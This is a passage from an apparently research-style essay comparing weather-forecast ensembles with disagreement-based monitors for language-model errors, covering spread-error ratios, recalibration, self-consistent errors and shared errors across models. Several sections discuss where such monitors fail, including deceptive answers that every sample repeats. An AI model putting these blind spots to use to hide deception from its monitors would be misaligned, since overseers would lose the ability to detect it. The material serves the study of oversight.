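An ensemble takes a lot of computing, so it should predict error better than methods that need less. Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, tested this on a year of ECMWF forecasts for North America. For the 500 hPa altitude four days ahead, the error had a correlation of 0.43 with the ensemble's spread, 0.27 with the average error at the same place over the previous 30 forecasts, and 0.25 with how steeply the predicted field changed from place to place. These predictors therefore explained about 18%, 7% and 6% of the variation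 in error. Spread was the best, and for this variable it did almost as well alone as all three combined. For temperature near the ground, however, past errors added useful information. The equivalent for a language model would be a record of how often it has failed on similar prompts. Studies of disagreement monitors should include such a baseline, which takes much less computing than ten new samples per prompt.

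Roulston sorted the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000. The scatter largely disappeared, and average error rose almost linearly with spread, as the theory predicts for averages over many cases.

### Small spread is more informative than large spread

A forecast with large spread can still be accurate. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on settled days, when spread is small, and 3 on unsettled days, when it is large. Small spread then nearly rules out an error larger than 3, which occurs on 0.3% of settled days and 32% of unsettled ones. But an error smaller than 1 still occurs on 26% of unsettled days, compared with 68% of settled ones.

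Toth and colleagues therefore recommend treating spread as an upper bound on the error, not as the expected error. Persson (2001), in *User Guide to ECMWF forecast products*, similarly advises forecasters not to withhold a forecast because spread is large, since the ensemble mean may still prove right, but to word it carefully and mention the alternatives. The asymmetry also appeared in Ziehmann's perfect-model test, so model flaws do not cause it.

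This is a problem for a disagreement monitor, which raises an alarm when the sampled chains vary widely, because many of its alarms will concern correct answers. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, but only if the model is sound.

### When agreement misleads

Forecast ensembles commonly have too little spread, a problem called underdispersion. Forecasters measure it with the spread-to-error ratio. They divide the average ensemble variance by the average squared error of the ensemble mean and take the square root, with a correction for the number of members. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the ratio should be about 1 for a reliable ensemble. Values below 1 usually indicate overconfidence.

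*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a ratio of spread to error of only about 0.43 for a system that predicts rain from radar images over the next few hours. If the errors were normally distributed, a range of two standard deviations on either side of the forecast would contain the true value about 61% of the time instead of 95%. But the ratio is nearly the same at all lead times, so the spread grows roughly in proportion to the error, and multiplying it by about 2.3 would correct its average size. Such consistent overconfidence does little harm to a monitor that only has to rank cases.

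Errors that all members share are more dangerous, as forecasts of tropical cyclones show. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, compared three ECMWF ensembles on forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026. They tested a traditional physics-based ensemble, a neural network trained on past weather (AIFS-ENS), and a hybrid that steered the physics-based model's large-scale flow towards a neural network's predictions. AIFS-ENS predicted the cyclones' positions best, gaining roughly 12 to 36 hours of lead time over the physics-based ensemble. But beyond the first 12 hours, its maximum winds were on average 23–30 knots (about 43–56 km/h) too weak, and the spread among its members was much smaller than this error.

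The likely cause is AIFS-ENS's grid, whose cells are about 28 kilometers wide, too coarse for the intense winds near a cyclone's center. All its members use the same grid, so running more of them would not have revealed the problem. The physics-based ensemble, with 9-kilometer cells, also underestimated the winds, but only by 10–15 knots, and its spread was closer to its error. Agreement within AIFS-ENS was therefore a poor guide to a storm's strength, even though it predicted the storm's path better than its competitors did.

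Toth and colleagues had warned that a small spread could accompany a large error caused by the model, because all members of the 1997 NCEP ensemble used the same model and differed only in their starting conditions. In a thesis on inconsistent forecasts, Richardson notes that a new ensemble occasionally introduces a weather scenario that no member of the previous one contained. Some misses happen by chance. Even if the truth is drawn from the same distribution as an ensemble's 50 members, it will fall outside their range 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time.

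### How forecasters repaired their ensembles

Forecasters have developed several remedies, each aimed at a different source of error.

Forecasters vary the starting conditions because they are uncertain about the present state of the atmosphere. In the system that Persson describes, ECMWF calculated which small changes would grow fastest over the next 48 hours, rather than adding random noise, because most small disturbances die out. It combined 25 such patterns, then added each combination to the best estimate of the atmosphere and also subtracted it, which gave 50 starting states. The size of the changes matched the plausible errors in that estimate. The ensemble therefore covered the uncertainties most likely to affect the forecast, whereas sampling from a language model involves no search for the changes that would most affect the answer.

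Randomized physics addresses uncertainty in the model. Weather models use simplified formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid cell. In October 1998 ECMWF began randomly varying the effects of these formulas by up to 50%, applying the same variation across areas of about 10 degrees for six hours at a time. Its current ensemble varies uncertain quantities inside the formulas. Kühbacher and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced underdispersion. These methods cannot correct a formula that is wrong in the same direction however it is varied, and they do not make the grid finer.

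Using several models helps with errors peculiar to one of them. In the Gulf of Alaska case, Toth and colleagues took the close match between the American and European ensemble means as a sign that a model error was unlikely. Such comparisons are now routine. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare ensembles from the world's forecasting centers for two decades. But all three ECMWF ensembles underestimated the cyclones' winds, so pooling them would have reduced the problem without removing it.

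Recalibration corrects a finished forecast using the outcomes of recent ones. If 6 of 10 members predict an event, but the event happened in only 45% of past cases with the same count, the forecaster issues a probability of 45% instead of 60%. Toth and colleagues did this with outcomes from the previous 30 days or so, giving the latest day a weight of 3%. Forecasters can also correct the members themselves. Persson shows a ten-day forecast from February 1996 for Volkel in the Netherlands in which nearly the whole ensemble was too cold. Much of the mismatch was removed by a filter fitted to earlier one-day forecasts, which adjusted each member according to how the error had varied with predicted temperature. Because the filter corrected cold members more than warm ones, it also reduced the spread.

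Recalibration can make probabilities reliable on average, but it does not improve the ensemble's ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. Toth and colleagues note that their recalibrated probabilities accounted for model error only on average over many cases. If the model is badly wrong one day in twenty, recalibration lowers confidence a little every day without identifying the bad day. It can also discard information. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* found that postprocessing could make the match between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but that doing so lost potential information in the changing spread.

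The same limit would apply to a disagreement monitor for deception. Past cases could show that a model deceives in 2% of the runs where all samples agree, but not which of those runs are deceptive.

### Machine-learned ensembles

Neural networks have changed weather forecasting since 2023, and they are more like language models than physics-based systems are. Early results showed that varying a network's input is not enough to produce a useful spread of forecasts. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier network trained to minimize the squared error of a single forecast. They varied its starting conditions and added noise to increase the spread, but the ensemble remained consistently overconfident. Training on squared error rewards a network for predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which removes much of the difference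 between them.

For every 12-hour step, GenCast starts from random noise and gradually refines the noise into one possible state of the atmosphere, so repeated runs give different but realistic forecasts. GenCast was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and its spread-to-error ratio was usually close to 1.

Many newer systems make the right amount of spread part of the training goal. ECMWF researchers took this approach in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), which describes the method behind AIFS-ENS. The score to be minimized is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For two members x₁ and x₂ and an actual value y, its usual form for training is

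score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalizes distance from the truth and the second gives credit for distance between the members. If the actual temperature is 25 degrees, two forecasts of 20 score 5, while forecasts of 18 and 22 score 3, although their average is the same. Too much spread also costs points over many cases, because both members will then often land far from the truth on the same side. On average, the network does best when its members follow the real distribution of outcomes. (Lang and colleagues use a slightly modified version to avoid a technical flaw in the formula.)

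*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a system that combines this kind of training with several models. FGN consists of four separately trained networks. At every step, each network also receives 32 random numbers that alter its internal calculations. The differences between networks represent uncertainty about the model, and the random numbers represent unpredictability in the weather. FGN was more accurate than GenCast, and its calibration was generally as good or better.

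Ratios reported in 2026 are mostly close to 1, with some telling exceptions:

- Over the first ten days, the system in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) had average ratios of 0.92 to 0.97 for six variables. But its estimates of the current weather, from which the forecasts start, were badly overconfident, with ratios of 0.43 to 0.68.
- Polichtchouk and colleagues found that AIFS-ENS had far too much spread in winds at the 500 hPa level during the first days. Beyond about day ten, its ratio was the closest to 1 of their three ensembles.
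- Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, reports ratios between 0.987 and 0.996 at every lead time up to 15 days, averaged over five variables. This was the best match among the ensembles in a widely used public comparison.

Sonny-ENS varies its forecasts by switching off random parts of its networks during each one, a technique called dropout that has no direct connection with the atmosphere. Cheon found that dropout disturbs the forecasts mainly in the tropics, but that the differences then grow fastest in the storm tracks farther north and south, where small errors also grow fastest in the real atmosphere. Across the map, the growth of the spread between forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability. Artificial randomness can evidently produce meaningful spread if a network is trained on enough outcomes, in this case 40 years of weather at 12-hour intervals.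 This is a hopeful sign for sampling from language models, whose randomness is also artificial, although their training rarely includes a score that rewards the right amount of disagreement.

A good ratio for one quantity doesn't guarantee a good ratio for another. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) created ensembles by randomly altering the internal parameters of four existing networks. At individual grid points, the ratios ten days ahead were between 0.94 and 1.11. For the average over the whole map, they ranged from 0.66 to 3.2, so one ensemble had more than three times the appropriate spread. Each of its members was slightly too high or too low nearly everywhere. These errors hardly mattered at any one place but did not cancel in the average. Similarly, a monitor that is well calibrated for single answers may be badly calibrated for the outcome of a long task. Even a ratio of exactly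 1 can hide errors that offset one another, as the critique of reliability measures showed.

### Why verified outcomes mattered most

Meteorologists could find and correct these faults because the weather soon showed whether each forecast was right. In Roulston's study, a single year at one lead time and for one region supplied over 900,000 pairs of spread and error, although pairs from neighboring places and days are far from independent. Error histories of ten days explained about a third less of the variation in error than histories of 30 days, and extending them to 40 to 60 days brought no further improvement.

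Forecasters saw the actual weather whether or not the ensemble members had disagreed, so they learned about errors in confident forecasts as well as uncertain ones. If they had checked only the forecasts with large spread, they would have missed the cases in which the members agreed and were wrong.

Weather forecasters also predicted the same quantities in the same places every day, and their systems changed slowly enough for past errors to remain relevant. According to Toth and colleagues, recalibration works only as long as the system behaves consistently over time. Language models receive new kinds of requests all the time, and their developers replace them every few months.

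Researchers often check forecasts against an "analysis", an estimate of the weather that combines observations with a forecast model and so may share some of that model's errors. When Polichtchouk and colleagues checked their hybrid ensemble against ECMWF's analysis, its forecasts of surface weather improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 15%, but the improvement was typically 1–3% when they used measurements from weather stations instead. A similar problem arises when one language model grades another, because both may make the same mistakes.

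For factual questions, researchers can compile answer keys that serve the same purpose as the weather record. Deception and unsafe actions are harder to check. To recalibrate a monitor for them, a developer would have to establish what the model actually did in many ordinary runs, including those in which every sample agreed and nothing looked wrong.

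## Question sets with known answers

Researchers have tested disagreement monitors on many question sets with answer keys. In most of these tests, disagreement identifies wrong answers better than chance, sometimes much better. But on hard questions, answers that nearly all samples share are often wrong.

### From voting to error detection

Researchers first compared reasoning chains to improve answers rather than to detect bad ones. According to Sakai and colleagues, majority voting became the standard way to combine samples after Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with one chain per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

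Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A vote over 64 samples is then right more than 95% of the time. If the model instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the same vote is right only about 20% of the time, half as often as a single sample.

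Majority voting often makes small models less likely to answer a hard question correctly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

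SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, detects errors by drawing several more responses to a prompt and scoring the original response by how well they support it. Some versions compare word sequences or embeddings, and others use a second model to look for contradictions. Semantic entropy appeared in the same year. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for it, the figure that later tests have to match.

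### Broader tests gave lower scores

Most of them have not matched it. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, covering trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. They used four open models and gave all the sampling methods the same five responses per prompt. A further model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each response by comparing it with reference answers. These are the average AUROCs for question answering:

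| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (looking for contradictions) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity of one response | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a response were under the model's own probabilities. It beat both sampling methods for all four models without extra samples, although it requires token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, here to separate right answers from wrong ones. It needs labeled examples and full access to the model.

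Across all kinds of task, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.76. Samples can contain useful disagreement even when semantic entropy scores low. On mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.51, but SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 on the same five responses, and a plain comparison of their wording scored 0.75. Semantic entropy may have scored low because it can put two solutions with the same result in different groups when many of their intermediate statements differ.

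The ranking of methods was similar in other languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors based on internal activity did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The models' accuracy fell sharply in languages with less training data, but the detectors' accuracy often fell several times less.

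### Errors that repeat in every sample

An average AUROC combines errors that disagreement detects easily with errors that it can hardly detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classified a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and as an inconsistent error if at least one differed in meaning.

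The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on TriviaQA. For each combination of model and question set, they built two collections of right and wrong answers, with equal numbers of wrong answers in each. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one collection and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations.

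| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did worse on self-consistent errors largely because these are defined as errors without measured disagreement. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because some right answers vary a little. All the other detectors also did worse on these errors, although the definition doesn't determine how they perform. Self-consistent errors resemble right answers in their token probabilities and, to a lesser degree, in the model's internal activity.

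Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

A monitor can get worse as the model improves if a larger share of the model's remaining errors are self-consistent. On SciQ with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. At those rates, the same monitor would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 if 20% of the model's errors were self-consistent, and about 0.63 if 60% were.

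To catch more of these errors, Tan and colleagues brought in a second model. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, recorded its internal activity, and trained a probe on that. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the second model's probe)

where λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on held-out data. When they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.05 to 0.10. It helped because the models tested seldom shared such errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently.

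In one test, Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's internal activity added nothing. This kind of checker needs only the text of the answer, so it could check a commercial model whose internals users can't inspect. It still needs labeled answers for training.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

The models that Tan and colleagues tested date from 2024 and answered without long reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by testing two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, with their reasoning mode on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. The models answered each of 1,171 questions from five sets eight times.

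Althoubi measured how likely two wrong answers to the same question were to match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if three of five wrong samples give one answer and two give another, the agreement rate is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. Switching reasoning on raised the average rate in all ten combinations of model and question set, typically by about 0.13. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's average rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The increase was similar when Althoubi compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, so it isn't merely because reasoning leaves harder questions unsolved.

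Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The fraction of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A disagreement monitor therefore has fewer errors to catch, but each one is more likely to look like a confident answer. Overall, the monitor performed slightly worse with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets. The larger model showed the same pattern, although not every question set did.

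### Common misconceptions

Some self-consistent errors probably come from misconceptions in the training data. TruthfulQA targets such misconceptions with 817 questions, and popular myths suggest a wrong answer to many of them.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested eleven models on it, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Probes of the models' internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, far above semantic entropy. On ordinary question sets the two methods did about equally well. Semantic entropy probably did worse on this set because a learned misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, can recur in every sample, while confabulations vary from sample to sample.

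The researchers tested the probes on right and wrong answers that they supplied, rather than on answers the models wrote. So the test shows that a model's internal activity differs between true and false answers, but not how often a probe would catch a misconception in normal use. A probe trained on one question set scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, which is close to guessing. Training on several sets raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for chat models with at least a billion parameters.

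The result also matters for detecting deception, because a model's internal activity might reveal it even if all the model's samples give the same deceptive answer.

### Does a majority share of 0.8 mean 80% right?

Agreement among samples is usually weaker evidence that an answer is right when the question is hard. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, and the participants ran each one 50 times. Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of the GPQA questions, with ten samples each. The table shows how often the majority answer on GPQA was right when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it.

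| Model | Majority answer right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57–64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% |

The models whose samples agreed most were not the most accurate. GPT-4.1 reached a share of 0.8 in 77% of cases, more often than GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answers were right slightly less often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that share on 88% of the questions, yet Sonnet got more of them right. Across questions, agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every GPT-4.1 model on both sets, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

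The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 again had an average share of 0.89 and an accuracy of 48%. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the gap. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed the same 6 of 46 questions, and all four chose the same option on one of them.

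Agreement is no better a sign of correctness in smaller models. In Bahuguna's tests, the answers with the most agreement were right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least. Figures from Sakai and colleagues imply that when at least 12 of their 16 groups of samples favored the same answer, that answer was right about 67% of the time. Ziehmann's temperature forecasts had a similar gap between agreement and accuracy.

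Results are better on easier questions. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) proposes a variant of majority voting and describes the link between agreement and accuracy as one of voting's key advantages. The variant was about as well calibrated as plain voting on mathematics and trivia questions.

There is little evidence of this kind for reasoning models. The Claude models come closest, because they reason internally even when the user asks for a direct answer. The group behind Sonnet's 80% includes shares up to 1, so that figure does not show perfect calibration. Expected calibration error, the average gap between share and accuracy after sorting the answers into groups by share, was 0.24 for Sonnet and 0.35 for Opus.

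Multiple-choice questions add a further difficulty, since a model can guess right. Althoubi derives a limit on the AUROC from this. Suppose a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses at random among the options on the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). At best, a monitor ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but it can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

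K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, scored 38.6% on GPQA's four-option questions, which gives K = 0.18. More than half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, which would limit its AUROC to 0.735. The measured AUROC of 0.605 is still poor, but much of its distance from 1 comes from the multiple-choice format.

### Agreement and stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes only one response, so a disagreement monitor should perform better to justify the extra samples, and it usually does. With Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues measured an average AUROC across all tasks of 0.58 for stated confidence and 0.68 to 0.69 for three methods that compare samples. But on question answering with the two Qwen3 models, stated confidence was about as good as SelfCheckGPT.

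Ding compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but with so few questions, the difference could be chance. The two signals may work best together. A score that combined them with the model's own true-or-false rating of its answer had an expected calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone.

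The probability of the final answer token is no substitute for comparing chains. In samples from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the majority, Bahuguna found that the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next best option. That probability mostly reflected the answer the chain had already settled on. In Althoubi's tests with reasoning switched on, the smaller Qwen3 model was more likely to be wrong when the answer token was more probable, after accounting for other signals. Althoubi also gave more weight to samples that looked more confident, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and question set improved significantly on an unweighted vote.

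### Carrying a recalibration to new questions

Users could recalibrate majority shares as forecasters recalibrate their probabilities, provided that the relation between share and accuracy stays the same for new questions.

Ding's results give a rough idea of how much the gap between average share and accuracy can change from one question set to another. GPT-4.1 had an average share of 0.89 and an accuracy of 48% on GPQA, a gap of 41 percentage points. On AIME the figures were 0.46 and 17%, a gap of 29 points, so a correction learned on GPQA would have overshot by 12 points. For GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning chains, the gaps were 21 and 17 points, so a correction would have carried over fairly well. But both sets are hard, whereas Althoubi's reasoning models solved about 95% of the problems in one mathematics set on a single attempt. Lowering the probability of a nearly unanimous answer there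 by 20 points would make it less accurate.

When a confidence score is applied to a new model, its ranking of answers stays more reliable than its probabilities. Althoubi combined six signals, including agreement, into one score, fitted it to one family of models and applied it to others. In five of six such transfers, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. But a score fitted to Google's Gemma models had an expected calibration error of 0.34 on the Olmo models, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted to Olmo itself. These tests changed the model, not the question type, but they suggest that an alarm threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for its successor even if the monitor still ranks answers well.

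More elaborate scores don't remove the problem. Althoubi's combined score, fitted on mathematics problems, did no better than plain agreement on the four other question sets. Datta and colleagues found that probes trained in English performed poorly in other languages until the training data included those languages.

### Is a unanimous answer safe?

Even when disagreement flags wrong answers better than chance, unanimous answers can still be wrong. Suppose a model's samples disagree on 60% of the questions it gets wrong and 25% of those it gets right, and are unanimous on the rest. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 questions at three levels of difficulty.

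| Wrong answers | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous and right | Error rate of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 720 | 2% |
| 200 | 80 | 600 | 12% |
| 600 | 240 | 300 | 44% |

A monitor that checks only for disagreement has an AUROC of about 0.68 in every row, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. But the error rate among unanimous answers depends heavily on how common errors are overall, so a researcher who had only the AUROC couldn't tell whether unanimous answers were reliable or wrong almost half the time.

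The last row is close to GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, where 48% of the answers with a share of at least 0.8 were wrong. On several questions, every participant who ran them got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples. On 28% of the questions, every participant's run had a share of at least 0.8 but at most 30% correct samples. Unanimity is reassuring only if someone has checked many unanimous answers from the same model on similar questions and found few errors.

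### The newest models on easy questions

Current models make few errors on easy questions, so their unanimous answers should be much safer there. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark that tests how dependable models are on such questions across repeats. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. Most people find the prompts simple. One, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

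The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated runs and the variants in a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

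These figures overstate how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries.

The results are mostly encouraging for a disagreement monitor. The five best models each solved every family at least once, so none lacked an ability that a whole family required. Repeated sampling can expose failures that come and go between runs. But a model can also be right on three variants and wrong on every run of the fourth. Someone who repeated only the fourth prompt would get a unanimous wrong answer, and would discover the problem only by changing the wording or the picture.

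## Varying the prompt or the model instead of the random seed

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, drawing more samples can't reveal the error, because they all share the same weights, training data and wording of the question. A wider ensemble rewords the prompt, changes the context around the question, or asks a different model. Each change can expose only errors that depend on what has changed.

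| What varies | What the members still share | Errors that may become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Weights, training data, wording, context | Those that come and go between samples |
| Wording or layout | Weights, training data, the facts supplied | Misreadings of one particular phrasing |
| Context, such as instructions or documents | Weights, training data | Those caused by a misleading hint, a missing document or one method of solution |
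| Model | The question itself, much public training text | Those peculiar to one model's training |

For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably repeat the error however the question is worded, but a second model may answer Canberra. Changing the model won't help if the question itself is faulty.

### How much averaging can remove

Suppose several models estimate a quantity, and each model's error is C + d, where C is the same for all the models and d is independent for each. Over many questions, C has a variance of 6 and d a variance of 4, so a single model's error has a variance of 10. As with samples from one model, averaging n models divides only the variance of d by n. The variance of the average error is therefore 6.4 for ten models and 6.04 for a hundred, and it can never fall below 6.

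More generally, if every member's error has variance v and every pair of errors has correlation r, then

variance of the average = r × v + (1 − r) × v/n

The variance of the ensemble's average cannot fall below r times the variance of one member, however many members the ensemble has. Averaging n members reduces variance as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is always less than 1/r. In the example, r is 0.6, so ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to less than 1.7.

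A disagreement monitor again misses the shared part, because the expected variance among the members is (1 − r) × v, or 4 in the example, no matter how large C is.

### Fermi estimates

A Fermi estimate is a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used questions that call for Fermi estimates to measure how much error the members of an ensemble share. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most models answered each question about 350 times, without seeing any other answers. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of 1.

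They split the error of sample k on question j into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the further error that all its samples share on question j, and uⱼₖ is the deviation of one sample.

| Errors compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two samples from one model, measured from their own mean on the question | −0.010 to 0.032 |
| Two samples from one model | 0.906 |
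| One sample from each of two models | 0.591 |
| Mean errors of two models on each question | 0.827 (0.64–0.67 by robust measures) |

The first row shows that repeated samples deviate from their own mean almost independently, as the theory assumes, but the deviations are small. The shared part cⱼ accounts for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors, and fresh samples can reveal only most of the remaining 9%.

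The last row shows that different models also err on the same questions and in the same direction. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate the figure of 0.827, which falls to between 0.64 and 0.67 if the calculation uses ranks, caps errors at five powers of ten, or leaves out the most extreme questions.

By the formula above, thirty samples from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent samples. Thirty answers as correlated as those from different models would be equivalent to 1.65. In practice, averaging thirty samples from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the samples had been equally likely to fall above or below the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

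All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, but this tendency explains only about 17% of the variance of cⱼ. Faulty reference answers also explain little of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

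Two experiments show that disagreement can change while the error stays nearly the same. In the first, raising the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the typical spread within a team of ten samples, from 0.100 to 0.438 powers of ten, but changed the error of the team's average by about 1% at most.

In the second, five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own over two further rounds. The typical spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the variance of their shared error fell by a median of only 0.9%. A monitor that measured disagreement after such a discussion would therefore report much more confidence with almost no gain in accuracy. It should instead compare the answers the copies gave before they saw one another's.

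Combining different models helped somewhat more than repeating one. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than teams of copies of each model. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were fairly small and answered with their reasoning modes off, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

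### Different models often choose the same wrong option

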